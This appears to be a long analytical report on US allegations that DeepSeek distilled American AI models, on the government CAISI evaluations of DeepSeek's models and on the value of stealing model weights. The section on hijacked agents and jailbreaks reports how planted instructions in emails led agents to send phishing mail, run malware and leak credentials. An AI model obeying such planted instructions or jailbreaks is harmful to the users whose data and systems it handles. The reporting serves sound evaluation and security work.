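DeepSeek's prompts were well chosen for training a reasoning model. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a chain of thought even when the developer doesn't show one. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A third group asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer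 conversations away from these subjects.

The 150,000 exchanges amount to about a fifth of the 800,000 R1 samples used to turn six small models into reasoning models. If the exchanges were as long as those samples, they would total about 800 million tokens, or about 0.005% of the text used to pre-train V3. That is far too little to give a model general knowledge, but it could make a noticeable difference as examples for fine-tuning. The exchanges would help less if they were used to grade answers, since R1-Zero's training involved scoring more than five million answers.

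Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, date DeepSeek's campaign or say which model the exchanges were for. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a stake in the issue, and in the same post it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it has long supported.

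### The government's advisory

The White House took up the charge in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. Kratsios wrote that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but conceded that they lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

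On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly published a much more detailed document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop AI.

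The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1. They also list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train "R1 and V3" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have used them for that release. These are Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, two previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough for DeepSeek to have used them. Two more entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. The list does not include o1, the model that R1 rivalled.

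Perhaps the agencies were using "R1 and V3" as names for model families. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and FDD mentions claims by some developers that the mid-2025 update of R1 drew on Gemini. The list makes more sense on this reading, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still doesn't fit, because it came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give. At best, the agencies combined evidence about several models into one list.

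The list of what DeepSeek supposedly extracted includes legal work, question answering, creative and occupational writing, assistant-style conversation and agentic functions (tasks a model carries out in several steps with software tools). It does not include mathematics or competition programming, the subjects that made R1 famous, though the agencies do list mathematics for Moonshot.

The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does leave out the cost of data, but adding the price of purchased outputs would not raise it much. R1's set of 800,000 samples contains 4.3 billion tokens. Buying that many output tokens at o1's list price of $60 per million would have cost about $260,000, and even a few purchases of that size would be small next to $5.6 million. The complaint is more reasonable if "true cost" includes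 what American companies spent on developing the models that wrote the data.

The advisory is not entirely independent of the companies' reports either. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says it relies on industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and repeats a detail Anthropic published in February, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their statement that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies may well have classified evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

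For R1 the accusations compare as follows:

| Date | Accuser | Evidence made public | Model concerned | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to January 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI | reports of heavy API traffic | V3 or R1, judging by the timing | no |
| January 2025 | David Sacks | none | R1, by implication | no |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee | a conclusion of "highly likely" | R1, according to Mahmood | no |
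| February 2026 | OpenAI | descriptions of employees' accounts and code | mainly successors to R1 | no |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | counts, types of prompt, grounds for attribution | not stated | no, the records are private |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | lists of models and capabilities | R1 and V3 | only against release dates |

### The replies

DeepSeek has said little. It did not immediately respond when Reuters, Bloomberg and the Associated Press asked about the accusations in 2026. Its fullest answer is in the *Nature* paper of September 2025 and the accompanying exchange with the journal's referees, where it said that its web data may contain the outputs of other models, but that it had not deliberately used any. The referees could question this, but nobody can confirm it from the published material because DeepSeek has not released its training data. The answer also predates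 OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's report, so it does not address the allegations in them.

The Chinese government has been more vocal. In a response of 9 September, translated by the National Law Review (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the American accusation "baseless" and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use everywhere. It objected to terms of use that exclude whole countries, and said that American security agencies were protecting the interests of individual companies. The ministry devoted most of the statement to defending distillation, which would be irrelevant if Chinese companies had not done any. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Neither ministry addressed the specific accounts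 or researchers that the American companies say they have identified.

The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies' own reports show they extensively distil Chinese models. This may be true, but DeepSeek gave everybody permission to train on R1's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, so a customer who does so breaks a contract.

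A better version of the complaint is that OpenAI and its competitors trained their own models on enormous amounts of text scraped from the web, much of it without asking the people who wrote it. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, accepts that any serious treatment of the subject has to answer this. It is awkward for American companies to say that anyone may learn from published writing but no one may learn from a chatbot's answers. Still, this affects whether they are entitled to object, not whether DeepSeek trained on their models' outputs.

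### Does any of this apply to R1 itself?

V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT is weak evidence for either deliberate distillation from OpenAI or training on ordinary web data that contained ChatGPT's outputs, because both would produce it. ChatGPT had been public for about two years when DeepSeek released V3, and people had posted many of its conversations online. A model trained to predict this text will learn that an AI assistant, when asked its name, often answers "ChatGPT". To prevent this, DeepSeek would have had to filter out such pages or correct the tendency in post-training.

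It is harder to argue that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought and customers could collect only its final answers. One partial way around this, which Anthropic describes, is to ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. SecureWorld says the agencies singled out DeepSeek for this kind of prompting. The final answers were also useful. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. These researchers were not at DeepSeek, but their work shows that people in China were already training on o1's outputs two months before R1 came out.

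The best evidence on DeepSeek's side is R1-Zero, which did not need a teacher model to supply answers or grade its own. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics competition, which leaves little improvement that copied reasoning could explain. Smaller replications by other groups also make DeepSeek's description of the training more credible.

The evidence is weakest for the base model, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly what text it learned from. That text included OpenAI outputs picked up from the web, and DeepSeek may have deliberately added more. However, these outputs could not have supplied all of R1's mathematical ability. GPT-4o, one of the two models on the agencies' list that are clearly old enough to have been used, scored only 9.3% on the same competition. DeepSeek's model could have learned from GPT-4o how to lay out a calculation or explain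 a result, but not how to solve problems that GPT-4o could not solve.

If DeepSeek did use American outputs deliberately for R1, they more likely went into the rest of its post-training. Many of the fine-tuning samples on writing and translation came from V3's own training data, which DeepSeek has not published either. Using them there would fit the agencies' list, which emphasizes writing, question answering and assistant-style conversation, as well as Microsoft's observation of heavy traffic in 2024. None of this proves that it happened, but it is plausible, and it would make both sides partly right. R1 would have gotten some of its fluency as a chatbot from OpenAI's models and most of its reasoning from reinforcement learning.

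### Distillation beyond DeepSeek

Training on the outputs of American models is common in China. In July 2026 Defense News published a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents from Chinese researchers, many at military-linked institutions. Researchers in one intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army had GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. A group at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Not every case in the review involves American outputs. In one, military researchers used distillation for its ordinary engineering purpose, shrinking an image-processing model so that it would run on a drone.

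The investigation that NDTV carried came out in November and was larger, covering more than 300 papers, patents, recruitment notices, and company and government documents. Some researchers were open about what they did. Alibaba researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

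These reviews make it more believable that DeepSeek did the same, but none of the examples they give comes from DeepSeek.

The newer accusations are also more specific. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. In July, Moonshot had already denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations.

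People disagree most about how much of China's progress in AI distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of Chinese AI development, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor, and warns against basing policy on the idea that Chinese companies only steal. Just Security, which is critical of these companies, acknowledges that the benefit is difficult to measure from outside.

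Mahmood points to timing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and he thinks copying would produce such a consistent gap but independent innovation probably would not. But one would expect a steady gap from any competent follower. Chinese researchers read the same published papers, they learn from each American release which approaches are worth trying, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling for everyone. Toner seems closer to the truth in arguing that distillation lets a developer skip or shorten some stages of training, mainly data creation, but still requires a strong base model, many chips and people who know how to use them.

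### Breach of contract, trade secrets and stolen weights

"Theft" in this debate can refer to three different offences, with different evidence behind each.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to establish. Training a competing model on Claude's or GPT's outputs without permission violates the terms of use. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the accounts it describes also broke its regional restrictions. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns they detected had breached their terms. Such a breach doesn't make distillation a crime, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

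Theft of trade secrets is a more serious charge, but it is much less certain to apply. It requires someone to acquire, by improper means, valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. A model's answers fit this definition poorly because the company shows them to any paying customer. Toner thinks the charge could apply if a developer used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically collected outputs qualify, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access may be more suitable where people used fraudulent accounts. In 2025, one security scholar asked Congress for a new criminal offence covering distillation that violates terms of service, which would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. By contrast, the jury that convicted Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, in January 2026 found that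 he had taken more than two thousand pages of the company's internal AI secrets, so the case did not depend on whether a chatbot's replies were confidential.

None of these accusations is that DeepSeek stole model weights, which would mean copying the weight file itself. Toner says nobody can steal a model wholesale through distillation.

News coverage often misses these differences. The Washington Examiner described Kratsios's memo as being about foreigners "cracking into" American networks to extract models, although the passage Lawfare quotes is about campaigns to distil them. CNN reported the September advisory as an accusation of trade-secret theft, but the agencies say in their own summary that the companies violated terms of use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful than either outlet when he threatened sanctions for distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft",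 which implies that some distillation does not.

### What would settle the matter

OpenAI and Microsoft presumably have records of what the suspicious accounts asked in 2024 and what they received, and DeepSeek has its training data. If an independent examiner could compare the two and found the same long passages word for word in both, that would nearly settle the question, provided the passages had never appeared on the public web. The comparison could also clear DeepSeek of training on what those accounts received. Neither side has much reason to show the other its files, but a neutral examiner could keep them confidential.

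A weaker test needs no cooperation from DeepSeek, because the weights of V3 and R1 are public. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. OpenAI could take the exact answers it sent to the suspected accounts, measure the probability R1 assigns to them, and compare it with the probability R1 assigns to similar answers sent to other customers. A clearly higher probability for the suspected accounts' answers would be good evidence of copying. Finding no difference would be less informative, since a passage may appear only once in training and leave hardly any trace in the model.

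Neither test would show whether R1 needed the copied text. To find out, somebody would have to train a large base model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, apply R1-Zero's method to it, and test how well it reasons. At V3's scale, the computing alone would cost several million dollars.

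## What did US government tests of DeepSeek's models find?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. Both compare them with American models, mostly closed ones. The gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones is a rough guide to what a thief would gain by stealing a closed model's weights instead of downloading DeepSeek's.

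In the first evaluation, DeepSeek's best model was close to the American models in general knowledge, well behind them at hacking, and much easier to trick into doing harm. In the second, a newer DeepSeek model performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier.

### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading US models by a government agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, its May update, R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss,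 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

The 19 benchmarks included well-known public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the weights that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own app may behave differently, for example if the company filters its answers.

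In December 2025, CAISI published a table that includes scores for most of these models on eight benchmarks. They are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | exploiting software vulnerabilities | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | hacking challenges | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
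| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing problems in real software | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | general knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
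| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

According to NIST's summary, the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. That figure is a relative difference at the bottom of the range. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a lead of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more, a lead of 33.5 points. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range as 20 to 80%.

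DeepSeek's models trailed American models most on tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a program or repairing one. In these tasks, a model has to run commands, read the results and recover from its mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, V3.1 was only about one point behind the best American model.

R1 did badly, solving a quarter of the SWE-Bench problems and a sixth of the Cybench challenges. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so the gap between them mostly reflects the whole field's progress in 2025. V3.1 is a fairer match for GPT-5 because both date from August, and CAISI used it for its headline findings on performance and cost. CAISI's results don't contradict DeepSeek's January claim that R1 was on par with o1, because CAISI did not test o1.

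Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is accurate for hacking but poorly describes the rest of the table, where V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three benchmarks and higher than gpt-oss on six. Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", whereas CAISI wrote that the models' shortcomings may pose a risk. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI described its results as preliminary and said it was not endorsing any model.

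The harshest critic of the evaluation was Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of AI models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". One of his complaints is that nobody outside the government can reproduce results from private benchmarks. That is a fair criticism of the tests CAISI keeps private. But CVE-Bench, Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified, which produced the widest gaps in hacking and software, are public, and so are DeepSeek's weights, so anyone with enough chips can check those scores.

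### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

AI agents can, for example, read and reply to a person's email. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data the agent is likely to read, such as an email or a website. The attack works if the agent follows those instructions.

CAISI tests this in simulated workplaces, so a successful attack does no damage. In earlier experiments with one of Anthropic's Claude models, CAISI used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo provides a mock office, travel service, Slack workspace and bank, each with tools for the agent.

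In the September evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on US frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login credentials.

The underlying rates are more informative than the factor of 12, because a ratio can become very large when the smaller number is close to zero. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. According to Daily Security Review, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none. At rates of 37% or 48%, it would be reckless to let an agent running on either DeepSeek model read untrusted email without further protection.

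CAISI also tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In an earlier test by Cisco, the American networking company, the original R1 did not block any of the harmful prompts, which came from HarmBench, a public data set that covers cybercrime and misinformation, among other subjects.

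Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. He objects that CAISI did not compare them with other open models, which he thinks generally have weaker protections than closed ones. He overlooks that CAISI included one open-weight model, gpt-oss, though it could also have added Llama or Mistral, as he suggests.

For a business choosing a model, these are probably the most important results in the evaluation. They matter much less for weight security, because anyone who has the weights, including a thief, can train the model to stop refusing. For the same reason, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates another Chinese open-weight model, treats jailbreak tests as only a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model.

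### Cost, political answers and downloads

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence is a comparison of two models. Across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Ticong reports that CAISI compared the cost of finishing the tasks, including retries and calls to software tools. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive by this measure if it writes more or needs more attempts.

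Hartford complains that CAISI gave no method for its claim about the cost per token, but CAISI was measuring something else. A better objection is that CAISI relied on a single American model. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained how it had chosen the two models and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The result shows that in September 2025 a customer could buy similar performance more cheaply from OpenAI. It doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general, and it has no bearing on what DeepSeek spent on training.

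To test for political bias, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and checked their answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the US models did, but the rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models.

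CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had reported the same trend in June, citing data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai that showed R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to then. The model often answered sensitive questions about China with stock responses that could have come from state media. CAISI ran the models itself, so it could tell that the bias is in the weights and does not depend on a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Nobody tested the American models for pro-American bias, as Hartford points out, so the figures measure only one kind of slant.

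Finally, NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. V3.1 also received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Ticong puts this about 25% above the first-month total for the American open-weight model used for comparison.

Growth of 1,000% is easier from a low starting point, and DeepSeek was not the only popular choice. CAISI's December figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month.

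Hartford's best criticism is that NIST presented the downloads alongside warnings about national security. Using DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, but running the downloaded weights on your own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. Hartford also says that CAISI found no backdoor or spyware in the weights, and NIST doesn't claim otherwise in its release. The risks CAISI demonstrated come from how the models respond to attackers and to political questions.

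### DeepSeek V4 Pro

By spring 2026, DeepSeek had a much stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The scores are in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
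|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing problems in real software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |
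| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but judged it less capable than DeepSeek had suggested. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

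Two of CAISI's benchmarks are held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen it. V4 scored more than 30 points below GPT-5.5 on both, but only 7 points below it on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified.

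DeepSeek could have trained V4 on the public tests, deliberately or by accident, but the scores don't establish that it did. V4 did just as badly, relative to GPT-5.5, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's later documentation describes as public. Some of the public tests are also too easy to separate the best models, such as PUMaC, on which GPT-5.5 scores 96%. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which V4 did well, and that these left out some of the long or unfamiliar tasks on which it does worst.

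CAISI took some precautions to keep its tests fair. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran only a sample of the challenges and estimated the rest. In its later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gave error margins of 5.4 points for V4's PortBench score and 2.6 for GPT-5.5's, which are small compared with a 34-point gap.

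V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal of the September cost result. Across the seven, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left in the comparison after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or had significantly higher prices per token. CAISI compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved.

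CAISI again used only one American model for comparison, but here that strengthens the finding, because V4 won most of the comparisons against the most cost-competitive American model CAISI could find. V4's pricing may be part of the reason. It cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but less for output and only a fifth as much for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Agents reread the same material repeatedly, so cheap cached input can save a lot of money.

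### How CAISI's ability scale works

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to turn nine sets of scores into a single figure such as "eight months". Pupils' raw marks are not comparable if some sit an easy exam and others a hard one, so the method estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

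Each model *i* has an ability *θ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI chooses the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results, weighting the five domains equally. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to compare the two countries over time.

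The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$$

The ratio of two models' odds of solving the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, not on the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales these abilities to resemble chess players' Elo ratings, so a model rated 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task.

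GPT-5.5 has a score of 1260 and V4 has 800. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3 to the power of 2.3 times as high, which is about 12.5 times. Take a task that V4 solves 10% of the time:

- V4's odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111.
- GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 × 0.111, or about 1.39.
- GPT-5.5's chance of success is 1.39 / (1 + 1.39), or about 58%.

The same 460 points make less difference to success rates on easier tasks. On tasks where V4 succeeds 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93%, and where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99%. Two models can therefore have similar scores on an easy benchmark and very different scores on a hard one.

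The factor of 12.5 is approximate. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI describes the scale as multiplying the odds by 10 for every 400 points, so 200 points multiply them by about 3.16 instead of 3. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 times V4's, and the chance in the example rises from 58% to 61%. Each model's score also has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, or odds roughly 10 to 16 times as high.

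The method's biggest weakness, which these margins do not cover, is that it gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, but was far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The scale combines these results into a 199-point deficit, as though Opus 4.6 had three times V4's odds of success on every task. If CAISI had given mathematics more weight and hacking less, V4 would have come out closer to the frontier.

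### What a lag of eight months means for weight security

The eight months are the time between the releases of V4 and an American model of about the same ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas an index from the research company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI is not neutral. The tasks listed on its web page include working with NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. But it also published findings that were inconvenient for American companies, including V4's lower costs and, two months later, that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI model. Any errors seem more likely to come from its choice of benchmarks than from dishonesty about the scores.

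For a government or company deciding how well to guard its weights, the separate scores are more useful than the average. In May 2026, someone who already had V4 would have gained very little in competition mathematics by stealing GPT-5.5, but a great deal in complicated programming and in hacking, where GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many challenges. A hostile intelligence service would presumably want those last two abilities most. CAISI's comparison over time covers only publicly released models, so if an American company had a better unreleased model, the gain from stealing it would have been larger.

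The evaluations contain no evidence about how DeepSeek obtained its models' capabilities. A model would get the same benchmark score whether its developer worked out the methods independently, trained on Claude's answers or used stolen weights.

OpenAI or Anthropic could check for stolen weights more directly by comparing DeepSeek's published weights with their own. If DeepSeek had released a stolen model after a little extra training, most of the weights would still be very close to the originals, which would be strong evidence of theft. Neither company has publicly claimed a match. The comparison would not detect distillation.

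## Did R1 show that stealing weights is unnecessary?

From 20 January 2025, anyone who wanted a model about as good as o1 could download one, so it is natural to ask why a rival would still bother to break into OpenAI. The argument that theft has become pointless goes like this:

1. A rival can get nearly the same capability as a closed model by training its own model, distilling the closed one or downloading an open-weight one.
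2. The little that stolen weights would add is not worth the cost and risk of stealing them.
3. Guarding the weights therefore achieves little.

R1 is good evidence for the first premise, at least in mathematics and competition programming. It doesn't establish the second, which depends on how much better the closed model is and for how long. The conclusion also has a problem, because the cost of stealing weights depends on how well they are guarded.

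Few people seem to have made the whole argument in print, and most stop at the first premise. 80,000 Hours, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, recalled that after R1 "everyone was saying: China had caught up", and called this half right. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post about a later Chinese model, expresses puzzlement that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

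In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) came closer to the full argument. She doubted that knowledge can "be contained by a handful of US AI companies" in the long run, and thought it almost impossible to prevent distillation completely. She advised the companies to rely on other advantages, such as computing resources and customers' trust. But she was writing about distillation and did not mention R1 or stolen weights. Extending her point to weights requires further argument, because a weight file spreads only if somebody copies it, while knowledge about training spreads through papers, job changes and a model's answers.

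### The marginal value of theft

The marginal value of stolen weights is what they give a thief beyond the best model he could get another way. For the December 2024 version of o1, this value was small and shrank quickly. Someone who stole o1 for mathematics or competition programming and needed two months to get it running would have finished after R1 was already free to download, though o1 would still have given him some advantage in factual recall.

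o1 is an extreme case, but every stolen model loses its advantage eventually. The weights stay as they were on the day of the theft while other developers keep improving theirs, and the advantage ends when the best available alternative catches up. If that takes *L* months, and the thief needs *d* months to put the weights to use, he is ahead for *L* − *d* months.

As an illustration, suppose that he needs two months to set up the chips and software:

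- If the alternative is eight months behind, he is ahead from month 2 to month 8, which is six months.
- If it is four months behind, he is ahead from month 2 to month 4, which is two months.
- If it is two months behind or less, he is never ahead.

The advantage also gets smaller every month. Suppose that ordinary progress adds *g* points of capability a month. After *t* months, the stolen model is *g*(*L* − *t*) points better than the alternative, and adding this up over the months in which the thief can use it gives:

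$$\int_d^L g\,(L-t)\,dt = \frac{g\,(L-d)^2}{2}$$

The total benefit is 18*g* with an eight-month lag and 2*g* with a four-month lag, so halving the lag cuts the benefit to a ninth. Real progress comes in jumps, and an extra benchmark point isn't always worth the same amount. Still, a few months' change in the lag can make a big difference to whether theft is worthwhile.

This calculation covers a single theft. An intruder who stayed inside the developer's network and copied each new model would keep his advantage, because he would always be running a model two months old while the best alternative was four or eight months behind.

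### How far behind open-weight models are

The two lags in the illustration are realistic. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and other estimates of the lag for open-weight models are as low as three or four months.

Open-weight models used to lag further behind closed ones. They took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML. R1 arrived only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up with the closed models.

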